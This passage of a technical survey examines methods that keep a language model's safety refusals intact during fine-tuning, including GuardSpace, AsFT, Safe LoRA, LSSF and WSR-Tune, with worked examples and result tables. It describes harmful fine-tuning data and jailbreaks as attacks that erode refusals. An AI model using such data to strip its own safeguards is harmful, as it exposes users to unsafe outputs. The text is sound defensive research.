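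*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds the restriction into LoRA. Its method, GuardSpace, sets each layer's weights to W′ + BAP, where B and A are the trainable factors and P, unusually, projects onto the *allowed* directions. These directions form the null space of the layer's inputs on harmful prompts, so BAPx = 0 for any such input x. Whatever values B and A take during training, each layer therefore gives its old output on those prompts, so the next layer receives its old input, and so on through the network.

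GuardSpace also freezes the parts of each matrix that matter most on harmful prompts, and initializes B and A from the parts that matter least. To test the freezing and the projector separately, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on school maths with 10% harmful examples. Plain LoRA gave 56.0% unsafe replies, freezing without the projector 52.0%, the projector without freezing 5.2%, and both together 3.6%. Freezing a component evidently does little if the trainable part can still add a change on top of it, so the constraint has to apply to their sum.

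### A worked example with two weights

Two weights, x and y, start at 0. The task loss is ½[(x − 1)² + (y − 1)²], which is lowest when both weights are 1. The alignment loss is ½(100x² + 0.01y²), with the same sensitivities as in the earlier toy model, so x is the critical weight.

| Constraint | Final (x, y) | Task loss | Alignment cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 0 | 50 |
| Uniform L², λ ≈ 99 | (0.01, 0.01) | 0.98 | 0.005 |
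| Fisher penalty, strength 1 | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.49 | 0.0098 |
| x protected exactly | (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.005 |

Protecting x exactly gives up half of the possible task improvement and almost no alignment. The uniform penalty moves both weights to 1/(1 + λ), so it matches that small loss of alignment only at λ ≈ 99, where the task loss is 0.98, barely below its initial 1.00. The Fisher penalty, which uses the true sensitivities, lets x move very slightly. Its task loss is about the same as with exact protection, and its loss of alignment is twice as large but still tiny.

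All of this assumes the developer knows that x is the critical weight. Suppose the estimate is off by an angle φ, so the protected direction is (cos φ, sin φ) instead of (1, 0). The weights can then move only along the line perpendicular to it, and training stops at the point on that line nearest to (1, 1). The last column below gives the alignment loss under a uniform penalty tuned to reach the same task loss.

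| Error φ | Task loss | Alignment cost, selective | Alignment cost, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.50 | 0.005 | 4.29 |
| 10° | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.64 |
| 15° | 0.75 | 1.68 | 0.90 |
| −10° | 0.33 | 2.03 | 9.09 |
| −15° | 0.25 | 5.03 | 12.50 |

An error of only 1° roughly quadruples the alignment loss, to 0.02, because alignment is 10,000 times as sensitive to x as to y and a slight tilt allows some change in x. At 10°, the loss is about 200 times its value with no error, and the selective constraint is only modestly better than the uniform penalty. The two are equal at about 12°, and by 15° the uniform penalty is clearly better.

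The sign of the error matters because task performance improves as x moves towards 1. With a positive error, raising y pushes x below zero, which harms both alignment and task performance. With a negative error, raising y pushes x towards 1, which harms alignment even more but improves task performance, so the selective constraint still outperforms the uniform one. The exact angles depend on the numbers chosen here, but the advantage of selectivity will always depend on how accurate the estimate is.

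### Why projecting the gradient is not enough

Applying P to the gradient works with plain gradient descent, because the update is the gradient times −α. But most language models are trained with Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m of the gradient and v of its square, and changes the weight by −α·m/(√v + ε), where ε is a tiny constant. Weights with small gradients therefore take larger steps than their gradients alone would give.

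The factors 1/(√v + ε) form a diagonal matrix D. If m lies entirely in the allowed subspace, then Pm = 0. But the step is proportional to Dm, and PDm is generally not zero, so part of the step leaks into the protected subspace. *Model Compression with Exact Budget Constraints via Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) derives how large this leak can be. D is the sum of its average part, d̄I, and a remainder, D − d̄I. The average part only rescales m, so it adds nothing along a protected direction u, and the leak there is uᵀ(D − d̄I)m. The leak grows as the factors become more uneven and is zero if they are all equal.

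In the two-weight example with the 10° error, the allowed direction is (−0.17, 0.98), and every projected gradient lies along it. Adam divides each coordinate by its own typical size, so the step points along (−1, 1) instead. Training settles near (−0.70, 0.70), where the alignment loss is 24.5 instead of 1.0 and the task loss is 1.49, which is worse than before training. With no error in the direction, there is no leak, because P selects a single weight and rescaling one weight doesn't mix it with others. The problem affects directions that combine many weights, as most estimated directions do.

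*UP-MOPD* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar counterexample for a looser constraint, which requires only that an update not raise the loss on any of several domains. Two domains have gradients (2, −1) and (0, 3), whose average is (1, 1). A step along (−1, −1) lowers both losses. But Adam might scale the first coordinate by 0.1, and the resulting step, (−0.1, −1), raises the first loss.

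Chavan and colleagues measured the leak in a real model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They trained it for 60 Adam steps on eight short sentence completions, which every version learned almost perfectly. They then measured the prediction loss per token on four unrelated sentences. This loss was about 2.81 before training.

| Where the projection acts | Share of the change in protected directions | Rise in loss on other text |
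|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 98% | 13.0 |
| Gradient only | 69% | 0.72 |
| Gradient and final update | 0% | 3.28 |
| Final update only | 0% | 0.13 |

Projecting the final update gave the best result on both measures. The method in the third row leaked nothing but still did more damage than the leaky version in the second row, so leakage alone isn't enough to judge a method. Chavan and colleagues attribute this damage to the size of the steps. Adam's running averages keep their normal scale when computed from the full gradient, but computing them from the small remainder left after projection produces wrongly scaled steps. The test used only eight training examples and one small model, but the leak itself follows from the algebra.

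Several alignment methods project gradients. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) projects the policy gradient into the null space of the inputs that general tasks produce, and *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) also uses orthogonal gradient projection. If a developer passes a projected gradient to Adam without further correction, the projection's guarantee no longer covers the weights.

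### Projecting the final update

The safe order is to let the optimiser work normally and correct the result:

1. Compute the full gradient of the task loss and give it to the optimiser.
2. Let the optimiser take its ordinary step, including momentum, scaling and weight decay.
3. Subtract the old weights from the new ones to get the realised update δ.
4. Replace δ with (I − P)δ, or with the two-sided version for a matrix, and add it to the old weights.

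The projection added 26 milliseconds to a 1.73-second training step when Chavan and colleagues constrained 252 matrices in an 8-billion-parameter model.

Step 3 matters because momentum and weight decay can both break a constraint on the gradient. Momentum is an average of past gradients, so it stays in the allowed subspace if they all did. But if a developer switches the constraint on partway through training, or changes P, the average still includes gradients from before the change. AdamW's weight decay also shrinks the protected part of the weights. Even at a rate of one millionth per step, every weight loses about 1% of its size over 10,000 steps. A weight frozen by setting its gradient to zero will also shrink if it stays in the optimiser.

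Rounding is a smaller problem. Zhu and colleagues take the difference between 32-bit copies of the weights before and after the step, and check the constraint again after rounding the result. Their gains from projecting the update instead of the gradient were also small. The average score across eight tests was 60.03 when projecting the update, 59.00 when projecting the gradient and 59.13 with no projection.

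Projecting the final update keeps the weights in the allowed subspace but doesn't guarantee that they stop at the best point there. At that point, the remaining gradient lies entirely in the protected subspace, but Adam's scaling turns it into a step that is partly allowed, so the weights keep moving. Gouk and colleagues, who also project after each step, note that it is unclear which measure of distance a projection should use with Adam. One option is to measure distance in Adam's scaling, which changes the correction to δ − DU(UᵀDU)⁻¹Uᵀδ. For an Adam step without weight decay, this satisfies the constraint and lets the weights stop at the best point, but it requires solving a small system of equations at each step.

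Another remedy is to change the optimiser. *Subspace Networks* (2025), which is about reducing communication in distributed training, makes AdamW's scaling constant along each row of a matrix. Row-wise scaling multiplies the matrix from the left and a projector on the inputs multiplies it from the right, so a projected update stays in the subspace after scaling. This wouldn't be enough for a two-sided projection. Weight decay also stays inside the subspace in that paper only because the weights themselves lie in it.

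### What changes with LoRA

With LoRA the optimiser updates the factors B and A, whereas the constraint usually concerns their product. One step changes the product by

δB·A + B·δA + δB·δA

and projecting the two gradients separately does not in general project this sum. If the constraint concerns only a layer's inputs, it is enough to keep the rows of A in the allowed subspace, and a constraint on outputs needs only the columns of B. Adam can still push either factor out, so the developer must project the factor after each step or put the projector into the forward computation, as GuardSpace does with BAP. Some protected directions are patterns across a whole matrix that don't separate into inputs and outputs. For those, a penalty on the product BA is simpler than a projection, because a projected product may no longer have low rank.

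The one substantial piece of evidence against projecting last comes from Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026). In *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*, they trained Mistral-7B with a memory-saving form of LoRA to label sentiment with codes, while trying to preserve answers it already got right. Their constraint removed any part of the step that would, to first order, raise the loss on examples of the old behaviour. They applied it either to the gradient before Adam or to the update after Adam, with eight random seeds for each.

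| Constraint | Old answers kept, before Adam (%) | Old answers kept, after Adam (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One for all old behaviour | 97.8 | 7.1 |
| Separate for each category | 96.7 | 70.7 |

Without any constraint the model kept 5.4%. Projecting before Adam again did much better on two further sets of 60 questions, which Ma and colleagues scored more strictly. The results were 54.6% against 3.7% with one constraint, and 77.4% against 24.3% with separate constraints. The updates in both arms satisfied their constraints.

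The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Chavan and colleagues blocked nearly all of a large fixed subspace, while Ma and colleagues blocked one direction, or one for each category, and recomputed it at every step. An update can satisfy such a narrow constraint exactly and still do harm through the curvature of the loss or through behaviour that the examples don't cover. Projecting before Adam also changes the running averages that affect all later steps, which may have helped here, although the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. A developer who wants PΔ = 0 has to project the final update, but must measure separately whether that preserves the old behaviour. In Ma and colleagues' setting, the less exact method preserved far more of it.

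## Estimating directions from the difference between an aligned and an unaligned model

The constraints described so far assume the protected directions are known, and the two-weight example showed that a fairly small error in them can cancel the benefit of selectivity. The estimation method that takes the least compute subtracts a model's weights before alignment from its weights after alignment and treats the difference as the direction of alignment. It needs no gradients and often no data.

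### Subtracting one checkpoint from another

For each weight matrix, the estimate is

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

This method requires two checkpoints (saved sets of weights) of the same architecture. Developers of open models such as Llama and Qwen usually release both a base model, which has only been pretrained, and a chat model, so anyone can subtract one set of weights from the other. If the base model isn't available, a developer can make an unaligned model by fine-tuning the chat model on harmful examples.

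The difference between a base model and a chat model contains everything the model learned in post-training, including how to hold a conversation and follow instructions. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Safe LoRA* that their difference matrix reflects both instruction tuning and safety training. Subtraction can't separate the two, so another test is needed to show whether V is specific to safety. Using a harmfully fine-tuned copy as the unaligned model avoids most of this problem, but V then also includes whatever else the copy learned from the harmful examples.

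### AsFT's projector and penalty

AsFT, which Yang and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, uses the base-to-chat difference during fine-tuning. It defines a projector for each matrix,

C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

and minimises

L_task + λ‖(I − C)ΔW‖²

where ΔW is the LoRA update. CΔW is the part of the update whose columns are combinations of the columns of V. Movement of that kind is free, and the penalty applies to the rest.

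Taken literally, this formula often penalises nothing. The attention matrices that Yang and colleagues trained in Llama-2-7B are square, 4,096 by 4,096, and the difference V between two fully trained matrices is almost certainly invertible. If it is, then C = VV⁻¹(Vᵀ)⁻¹Vᵀ = I, and the penalty is zero for every update. Yang and colleagues report that V has an effective rank of about 700 out of roughly 4,000, but they define effective rank as the sum of the singular values divided by the largest one. A low value means that a few directions dominate, but the others can still be present.

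In practice, they replace C with a faster approximation from Safe LoRA,

Ĉ = VVᵀ/‖V‖_F

where ‖V‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of V. This is not a projector. Doubling V doubles Ĉ, whereas a projector depends only on which directions V spans.

The scale of Ĉ determines how far the penalty departs from uniform constraints. The eigenvalues of Ĉ are the factors by which it multiplies different directions, and they add up to ‖V‖_F. For a square matrix, their average therefore equals the root-mean-square size of an entry in V. If post-training typically changed each weight by 0.001, Ĉ would multiply directions by 0.001 on average, and with an effective rank of 700, even the largest factor would be at most about 0.03. I − Ĉ would then be almost the identity, and the penalty would be almost λ‖ΔW‖², which is L²-SP. The 0.001 is only illustrative, but most weights in such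 models are no larger than a few hundredths, so the average factor must be small.

### The narrow safety basin

Yang and colleagues justify the penalty with an experiment on how far a model's weights can move before it stops refusing harmful requests. They moved the model's weights along combinations of the alignment direction and a harmful direction, scaling each direction to the size of each layer's weights. The harmful direction was the change in weights after fine-tuning the chat model on 1,000 harmful examples. They then counted how many of 80 harmful requests the model answered without a recognisable refusal phrase.

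All three models tolerated much larger weight changes along the alignment direction than across it. Relative to the size of the weights, the limits were 0.129 along and 0.010 across for Llama-2, 0.659 and 0.015 for Qwen-2, and 0.307 and 0.005 for Gemma-2. Yang and colleagues call this long, thin region of tolerated changes a "narrow safety basin".

This experiment compares the alignment direction with a direction chosen because it destroys refusals. It doesn't show that the millions of other directions perpendicular to V are dangerous. In fact, Yang and colleagues start from earlier work in which models stayed safe under moderate changes in random directions, which are almost always nearly perpendicular to V.

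They also point out that the harmful direction is closer to perpendicular to V than random directions are, with a cosine similarity of 0.0006 against 0.0085. But two independent random vectors with as many entries as one of these matrices would typically have a cosine of about 0.0002, so the surprising value is the 0.0085 for random directions. The 0.0006 mostly shows that the harmful update is nearly unrelated to V.

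Movement along the alignment direction isn't always safe either. The update −V turns the chat model back into the base model, which lacks the safeguards that AsFT is meant to preserve. Since −V lies entirely along the alignment direction, the exact form of AsFT's penalty is zero for this update.

### What AsFT achieved

The main experiments fine-tuned models with rank-8 LoRA for ten passes over 1,000 examples, 10% of which were harmful. Yang and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on four tasks (film-review sentiment, news classification, school maths and general instructions), and tested Llama-2, Llama-3, Qwen-2 and Gemma-2 on news classification. Their "harmful score" is the percentage of replies to harmful requests that are unsafe, which differs from the 1-to-5 harmfulness score. SafeInstr, one of the methods they compared, mixes safety examples into the training data.

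| Method | Unsafe replies, average of four tasks (%) | Task score, average of four tasks | Unsafe replies, average of four models (%) | News accuracy, average of four models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 35.5 | 63.1 | 43.1 | 88.3 |
| Safe LoRA | 14.5 | 62.2 | 12.2 | 84.8 |
| SafeInstr | 13.6 | 59.9 | 12.6 | 85.4 |
| Lisa, from the chat model | 10.8 | 63.0 | 19.7 | 86.2 |
| AsFT | 6.9 | 65.6 | 7.6 | 87.8 |

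AsFT had the lowest average rate of unsafe replies in both sets of experiments, with little or no loss of task performance. It also worked with full fine-tuning on news classification, where it cut unsafe replies from 22.0% to 5.0% on average and added 7.5% to training time. With 60% harmful data, 22.0% of replies were still unsafe, compared with 64.4% after plain fine-tuning.

Most of this protection is against deliberately poisoned data. When the news data contained no harmful examples, the rate was 2.4% with plain fine-tuning and 1.6% with AsFT, so there was little room for improvement. On clean maths data, AsFT cut the rate from 8.8% to 2.4%. The SafeInstr comparison is also quite weak, because it used only a tenth as many safety examples as harmful ones, or about 10 in 1,000.

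The maths figures are not entirely consistent. With λ = 1 and 10% harmful data, the main results give 14.4% unsafe replies and 26.0% accuracy, but a separate test of different penalty strengths gives 3.2% and 23.8% at the same setting.

Yang and colleagues also reversed the constraint, penalising movement along the alignment direction. Unsafe replies remained common at every penalty strength, which they take as evidence that the perpendicular directions are the dangerous ones. But if the reversed version also used Ĉ, its penalty was λ‖ĈΔW‖². In the example with typical changes of 0.001, that is at most about a thousandth as strong as the normal penalty at the same λ, so the reversed constraint could have failed because it was too weak.

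A variant of AsFT for models without a public base version estimates harmful directions by training on harmful data, then steers fine-tuning away from them. Across five sizes of news dataset, it reduced unsafe replies from an average of 14.8% to 9.0%. Standard AsFT, which penalises changes in nearly all directions, reduced them to 3.2%. Accuracy was about 84% in all three cases.

### Safe LoRA: projecting after training

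Safe LoRA came first, in 2024, and leaves training itself unchanged:

1. Fine-tune with LoRA as usual.
2. For each matrix, compute ĈΔW and its cosine similarity to the original update ΔW.
3. Where the similarity is below a threshold τ, replace ΔW with ĈΔW. Leave the other matrices alone.

It has the same target as AsFT, whose penalty also requires ΔW = CΔW in the limit of large λ.

Hsu and colleagues first trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and projected every trained matrix. Attack success rose from 3.03% to 95.76% after training and returned to 3.03% after projection. The score on MT-Bench, a test of chat quality marked out of 10, fell from 6.31 to 4.54 and recovered to 6.34. The projected model's scores are nearly the same as the original model's, as one would expect if multiplying by Ĉ removes almost all of the update.

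A more realistic test mixed those 100 examples with 1,000 dialogues to summarise. With τ = 0.35, the method projected 7 of the 64 trained matrices. Attack success fell from 45.45% to 8.79%, while the word-overlap score for summaries, which was 34% before fine-tuning, fell only from 50.66% to 49.79%. The cosine in step 2 doesn't depend on the scale of Ĉ, so V does affect which matrices are projected. The test lacked a control that set the updates in those seven matrices to zero. *Safe Pruning LoRA* (2025) does roughly this, using the same difference matrix to choose which LoRA layers to prune.

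Hsu and colleagues also tried the exact projector after training on the harmful examples. The harmfulness score was 1.18, compared with 1.055 for the approximation. An identity matrix would have left the score at 4.66, so the projector they computed was evidently not the identity. Rounding errors when inverting a nearly singular matrix may explain this.

Hsu and colleagues got nearly the same results when they replaced the base model with a harmfully fine-tuned copy. Similarly, *SafeMERGE* (2025) reports that most projections for Qwen-2 were the same whether the subspace was built with the base model or with a model tuned on 500 safety examples. This could mean that the estimate is robust, or that the outcome depends little on V.

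Later tests gave mixed results. In *CSULoRA*, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on instruction data with 5% unsafe examples and applied Safe LoRA with τ = 0.5. Attack success fell from 48.85% to 4.04% on Gemma-3-4B but rose slightly on Llama-3.2-3B, from 60.58% to 62.12%.

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues' own method uses true projectors. It keeps just enough of the largest input and output directions of V to account for 95% of V's squared size. It leaves the part of the update that lies within both sets unchanged and shrinks the other parts, with the largest shrinking most. This reduced attack success to 1.73% on Llama and 1.35% on Gemma. They did not compare the method with shrinking the whole update equally, as in model averaging, so it is hard to tell how much the directions contributed.

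### LSSF: adding a low-rank safety part back

In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) also repair a model after fine-tuning, but they keep the fine-tuning update and add to it. They first train a copy of the aligned model on 500 harmful questions with harmful answers, then subtract the copy's weights from the aligned model's to get a safety vector, δ_safe, for each matrix.

Adding all of δ_safe to the fine-tuned model is an existing method called RESTA, and it can badly damage task performance. Zhou and colleagues therefore add only the part that lies in a low-rank safety subspace. They run 128 harmful requests, paired with refusals, through the aligned model and collect each layer's outputs. After standardising the outputs, they apply singular value decomposition and keep the first r output directions as the columns of U. The repaired weights are

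W_repaired = W_fine-tuned + αUUᵀδ_safe

with α controlling how much to add. In the full version, the leading directions also get extra weight.

The number of directions r varies from matrix to matrix. Direction i has a share pᵢ = σᵢ²/Σσⱼ², where σᵢ is the i-th singular value. The method adds up the entropy terms −pᵢ log pᵢ, starting from the largest direction, and stops once the sum passes a fraction η of the total over all directions. Suppose the shares are 0.60, 0.32, 0.06 and 0.02, and η = 0.9. The running sum reaches 33%, 73% and then 91% of the total, so r = 3. A rule that kept 90% of Σσⱼ² would stop at two directions, because 0.60 + 0.32 = 0.92. The entropy rule gives small directions more weight, so it tends to keep more of them. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, at η = 0.9, the share of directions kept differed by more than 30 percentage points between two of the attention matrices.

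Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to sort questions by topic, with harmful examples in the data.

| Method | Topic accuracy | Refusal rate on AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| Adding the whole safety vector (RESTA) | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Adding the low-rank part (LSSF) | 0.64 | 1.00 |

This is a clear gain from selecting part of a weight difference, although LSSF needs the model's activations as well as V to select that part. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether the repaired models refuse more harmless requests, which is an obvious risk when the repair pushes the model towards refusing. The safety vector is the same regardless of how much safety the fine-tuning removed, so the amount to add has to be tuned.

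### Two opposite prescriptions

Most selective methods treat the estimated subspace as fragile and restrict movement only there. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025), for example, splits each update in two and treats the part inside its alignment subspace as sensitive and the part outside as task-specific. AsFT and Safe LoRA do the reverse, allowing movement inside the estimated subspace and restricting it everywhere else. Both kinds of method use the word "alignment" for their subspace, but in AlignGuard-LoRA it means directions in which small changes damage refusals, and in AsFT it means the direction in which post-training moved the model.

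A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can change in 16.8 million independent directions, and the two approaches leave very different numbers of them free. The first row below uses roughly the number of safety-critical ranks that Wei and colleagues found by pruning, and the second uses the effective rank of V.

| Rule | Directions left free | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Ban changes to 100 output directions | 16.4 million | 97.6% |
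| Allow changes to 700 output directions only | 2.9 million | 17.1% |
| Allow only multiples of V | 1 | 0.000006% |
| AsFT with the exact projector, if V is invertible | 16.8 million | 100% |
| AsFT with the approximation Ĉ | None completely free | 0% |

The third row matches the usual description of AsFT, in which a single direction is safe. The last row shows what the approximation does. Both rows are much closer to a uniform constraint than to the first row.

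A toy model illustrates how the choice of constrained directions affects task loss. Suppose the task loss is ½Σ(xᵢ − 1)² over 100 weights that all start at 0, so the loss starts at 50. One weight is the alignment direction, one is harmful, and the other 98 affect only the task. A penalty of (λ/2)xᵢ² with λ = 9 holds a weight at 0.1. If the penalty applies only to the harmful weight, the final task loss is 0.4. If it applies to everything except the alignment direction, as in AsFT, the loss is 40.1, and if it applies to all 100 weights, the loss is 40.5. All three penalties hold the harmful weight at 0.1, so the AsFT-style penalty has almost no advantage over the uniform one in this model.

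In real models, AsFT reduces task performance much less than that, probably because tasks such as news classification need little movement of the weights. But at very strong settings, its effect resembles that of a uniform penalty. At λ = 100, unsafe replies on the news task fell to 0.8%, but accuracy fell from 84.3% to 74.5% on that task and from 26.0% to 15.6% on maths.

AsFT's good results could just as well come from a well-tuned uniform penalty as from the alignment direction, because Yang and colleagues did not run the two comparisons that would distinguish these explanations. One is with plain L²-SP at the same strength, and the other is with a matched random control, which replaces V with a random matrix that has the same singular values. Their closest baseline is Lisa, which has a uniform proximal term but a different training schedule.

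## Estimating directions from the model's activations

The difference between two checkpoints includes the effects of safety training and everything else that changed between them. A developer can make a more targeted estimate from activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it reads and writes, by recording them on harmful prompts alone. This requires only one pass through the model per prompt and no unaligned checkpoint.

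### Why a layer's inputs matter for its weights

A linear layer multiplies its input vector x by a weight matrix W. Adding ΔW to the weights changes the output from Wx to Wx + ΔWx. If ΔWx is zero for every input the layer receives on a prompt, the layer's outputs on that prompt stay the same, however large ΔW is.

The usual procedure is:

1. Run a few hundred harmful prompts, sometimes followed by refusals, through the reference model.
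2. At each layer, record the input vector at every token. These vectors are the columns of a matrix H.
3. Compute HHᵀ, the covariance of the inputs (without subtracting their mean). For a layer with 4,096 inputs this is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, however many tokens there are.
4. Decompose it as HHᵀ = UΣUᵀ. The columns uⱼ of U are perpendicular input directions, and the eigenvalue σⱼ is the total squared size of the inputs along uⱼ.
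5. Keep the k directions with the largest eigenvalues as U_k, and protect them with the projector P = U_kU_kᵀ.

The total squared change in the layer's outputs on those tokens is then

‖ΔWH‖² = Σⱼ σⱼ‖ΔWuⱼ‖²

This has the same form as the general quadratic penalty, with σⱼ as the coefficient on changes in how the layer responds to uⱼ. Keeping only the leading directions replaces the large coefficients with a hard constraint, ΔWP = 0, and sets the small ones to zero.

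Suppose a layer has two inputs, and two harmful tokens produce the input vectors (3, 0.1) and (2, −0.1). With these vectors as the columns of H, HHᵀ has 13 and 0.02 on its diagonal and 0.1 elsewhere, so the leading direction is almost exactly the first input. If a weight on the first input changes by 0.1, the squared changes in the layer's output over the two tokens add up to 0.13. The same change to a weight on the second input gives 0.0002.

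The eigenvalues measure how much an output changes, but not whether the change affects refusals. A direction may have a large eigenvalue because all text activates it. Gradients can help measure the effect on refusals. The gradient of any loss with respect to W is a sum of terms δxᵀ, where x is the layer's input and δ is the sensitivity of the loss to the layer's output. On the sampled prompts, the gradient therefore lies within the span of the recorded inputs, and δ determines how much each input contributes.

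### GuardSpace

GuardSpace, a LoRA method that Zhang and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, uses the covariance C both to choose what to train and to restrict the training.

To choose what to train, GuardSpace applies singular value decomposition to WC instead of W, then multiplies by C⁻¹ to recover W. This splits W into rank-one parts ordered by how strongly they respond to harmful prompts. GuardSpace freezes all but the 128 weakest parts, which become the starting values of the LoRA factors B and A. If C is not invertible, it adds a positive number to C's diagonal until it is.

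The ordering seems to work. Zhang and colleagues deleted up to 1,024 of the weakest parts from Llama-2-7B-Chat without further training, and attack success stayed between 1.82% and 5.15%. Deleting the same number of parts from an ordinary decomposition of W eliminated the model's refusals.

GuardSpace restricts training by including a projector P onto the null space of C in the trainable part, BAP. Zhang and colleagues build P from the eigenvectors of C whose eigenvalues are exactly zero, but C may not have any. They use 520 prompts, and if each had 15 tokens, the layer would receive 7,800 input vectors, easily enough to span all 4,096 dimensions. In practice the method presumably treats very small eigenvalues as zero, so it preserves the old outputs only approximately.

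Fewer prompts leave a larger null space and therefore a weaker constraint. After training on school maths, 24.8% of replies to harmful requests were unsafe with 120 prompts, 4.4% with 220, and 3.6% with 520. Maths accuracy stayed between 26.8% and 28.2%, so the extra protection had little effect on learning.

The projector provides nearly all of the protection in three other settings, as it did in the earlier results on maths. The figures are percentages of unsafe replies after training on data in which 10% of the examples are harmful.

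| Version | Llama-2, news | Mistral, maths | Mistral, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 17.6 | 60.0 | 54.8 |
| Weakest parts trained, no projector | 58.8 | 61.6 | 57.6 |
| Projector, ordinary LoRA start | 6.0 | 14.8 | 16.4 |
| Both (GuardSpace) | 2.4 | 12.4 | 11.6 |

Without the projector, training only the parts that matter least for harmful prompts was no safer than plain LoRA, and on the news task it was much worse.

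Across four tasks, an average of 2.7% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies were unsafe after fine-tuning with GuardSpace, compared with 43.1% with plain LoRA and 8.1% with AsFT. The rate before any fine-tuning was 4.4%. GuardSpace's average task score was 64.4, slightly higher than plain LoRA's 62.7. On four other models trained on maths, GuardSpace's average unsafe rate was 7.6%, close to the 6.7% before training. Its advantage over AsFT depends on the amount of harmful data. When 20% of the maths examples were harmful, the unsafe rate was 2.4% with GuardSpace and 20.8% with AsFT. With clean data, AsFT's rate was slightly lower, at 2.4% compared with GuardSpace's 2.8%.

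The task scores aren't directly comparable, because GuardSpace trains 128 components in each matrix and the rival methods use rank-8 LoRA. Zhang and colleagues checked for excessive refusal with only three borderline requests and did not measure its rate. Preparing the projector takes 17 to 25 minutes for models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and training then takes no longer than with ordinary LoRA.

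They included a random control, which is rare in this field. They replaced the null-space projector with a random one and tracked attack success over ten epochs. Attack success stayed very low with the null-space projector, and with no projector it exceeded 20% only after six or seven epochs. With the random projector, it was close to 100% from the first epoch. A random restriction on training should not do so much more damage than no restriction, so the random matrix may have been badly scaled or may not have been a true projector. The result shows that an arbitrary matrix gives no protection, but it doesn't show how well a random subspace of equal size would do.

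### Variants on the output side and with activation penalties

An earlier method used the layer's outputs instead of its inputs. Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, ran about 300 harmful prompts with safe responses through the model, took the leading directions of the outputs WH as U_C, and multiplied the LoRA addition on the left:

ΔW = (I − U_CU_Cᵀ)BA

The addition then can't change the output along the directions that the model uses for refusals, but it can still change the output for a harmful prompt along any other direction. If the method protects 32 output directions out of 4,096, the other 4,064 are unprotected. This may explain why later researchers had little success with SaLoRA. Zhang and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it did worse than every other defence when they ran it.

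Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, return to the input side and set an explicit threshold below which an eigenvalue counts as zero. They also argue that no constraint on weights is enough by itself. To first order, and leaving aside the layer's nonlinearity, its output changes by

W₀Δh + ΔWh₀

where W₀ is the original weight matrix, h₀ is the layer's original input and Δh is the change in that input. Restricting ΔW removes only the second term.

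The argument is weaker than it looks. Because the prompt doesn't change, Δh can only come from changes to the weights of earlier layers. If every trained layer satisfied ΔWH = 0 exactly, Δh would be zero throughout the network on the sampled prompts. The argument applies when the null space is approximate, when some trained layers have no projector, or when the prompt is new. Peng and colleagues describe a projector only for the last matrix in each feed-forward block, so changes to other weights could well alter that matrix's inputs.

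Peng and colleagues therefore add a penalty on activations. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into a small number of active features, to find features connected with refusal, and they penalize changes in those features on harmful prompts. They report that the combination gave the lowest harmfulness of the methods they compared on four models. However, their algorithm projects the gradient, so with Adam some of the update would still be in the protected directions.

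### WSR-Tune: rotating the weights before freezing them

GuardSpace treats an input direction as protected for every output of the layer. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, protect it only for the outputs where it seems to matter. Their method, WSR-Tune, combines activations with gradients:

1. For each layer, compute U from the inputs on harmful prompts and their refusals.
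2. Replace W with W̃ = WU. The entry W̃ᵢⱼ is the strength with which output i responds to input direction uⱼ. U is a rotation (possibly with a reflection), so the model still computes the same function.
3. Add up the absolute gradient of the loss on refusals with respect to each entry of W̃.
4. Freeze the 10% of entries with the highest totals in each matrix, and train the rest on the new task.

Freezing W̃ᵢⱼ means that row i of ΔW must be perpendicular to uⱼ. This constrains combinations of the original weights. About 98% of the individual weights can still change, as long as their changes cancel along the frozen directions. The optimiser works directly on W̃, so Adam's scaling does not change the frozen entries, although it can when a developer projects only the gradient.

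Kim and colleagues tested the parts of the method by fully fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless school maths. They averaged attack success over direct harmful requests and three jailbreak methods, which rewrite requests to get around refusals.

| Method | Attack success (%) | Maths accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 20.78 | 41.17 |
| Important entries frozen, ordinary coordinates | 9.17 | 40.41 |
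| Important entries frozen after rotation (WSR-Tune) | 6.90 | 38.99 |

Freezing important weights in ordinary coordinates, without the rotation, accounts for 11.6 points of the 13.9-point reduction in attack success, or 84%. Adding the rotation reduces attack success by another 2.3 points and accuracy by 1.4. Direct requests never succeeded after either plain fine-tuning or WSR-Tune in this experiment, so the 13.9-point difference comes entirely from jailbreaks.

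The rotation helped more in another of Kim and colleagues' experiments, on a safety-tuned version of Llama-2-7B. Attack success was 53.84% after plain fine-tuning, 33.95% with 10% of the ordinary weights frozen, and 14.67% using WSR-Tune with the same share frozen. The rotation accounted for about half of the improvement, although they do not report task accuracy alongside these figures.

They also varied the share of entries frozen in the chat model.

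| Share frozen | Attack success (%) | Maths accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.82 | 38.82 |
| 5% | 6.37 | 39.04 |
| 10% | 6.90 | 38.99 |
| 15% | 6.76 | 39.88 |
| 20% | 5.59 | 38.36 |
| 30% | 8.07 | 40.41 |
| 40% | 5.30 | 38.36 |
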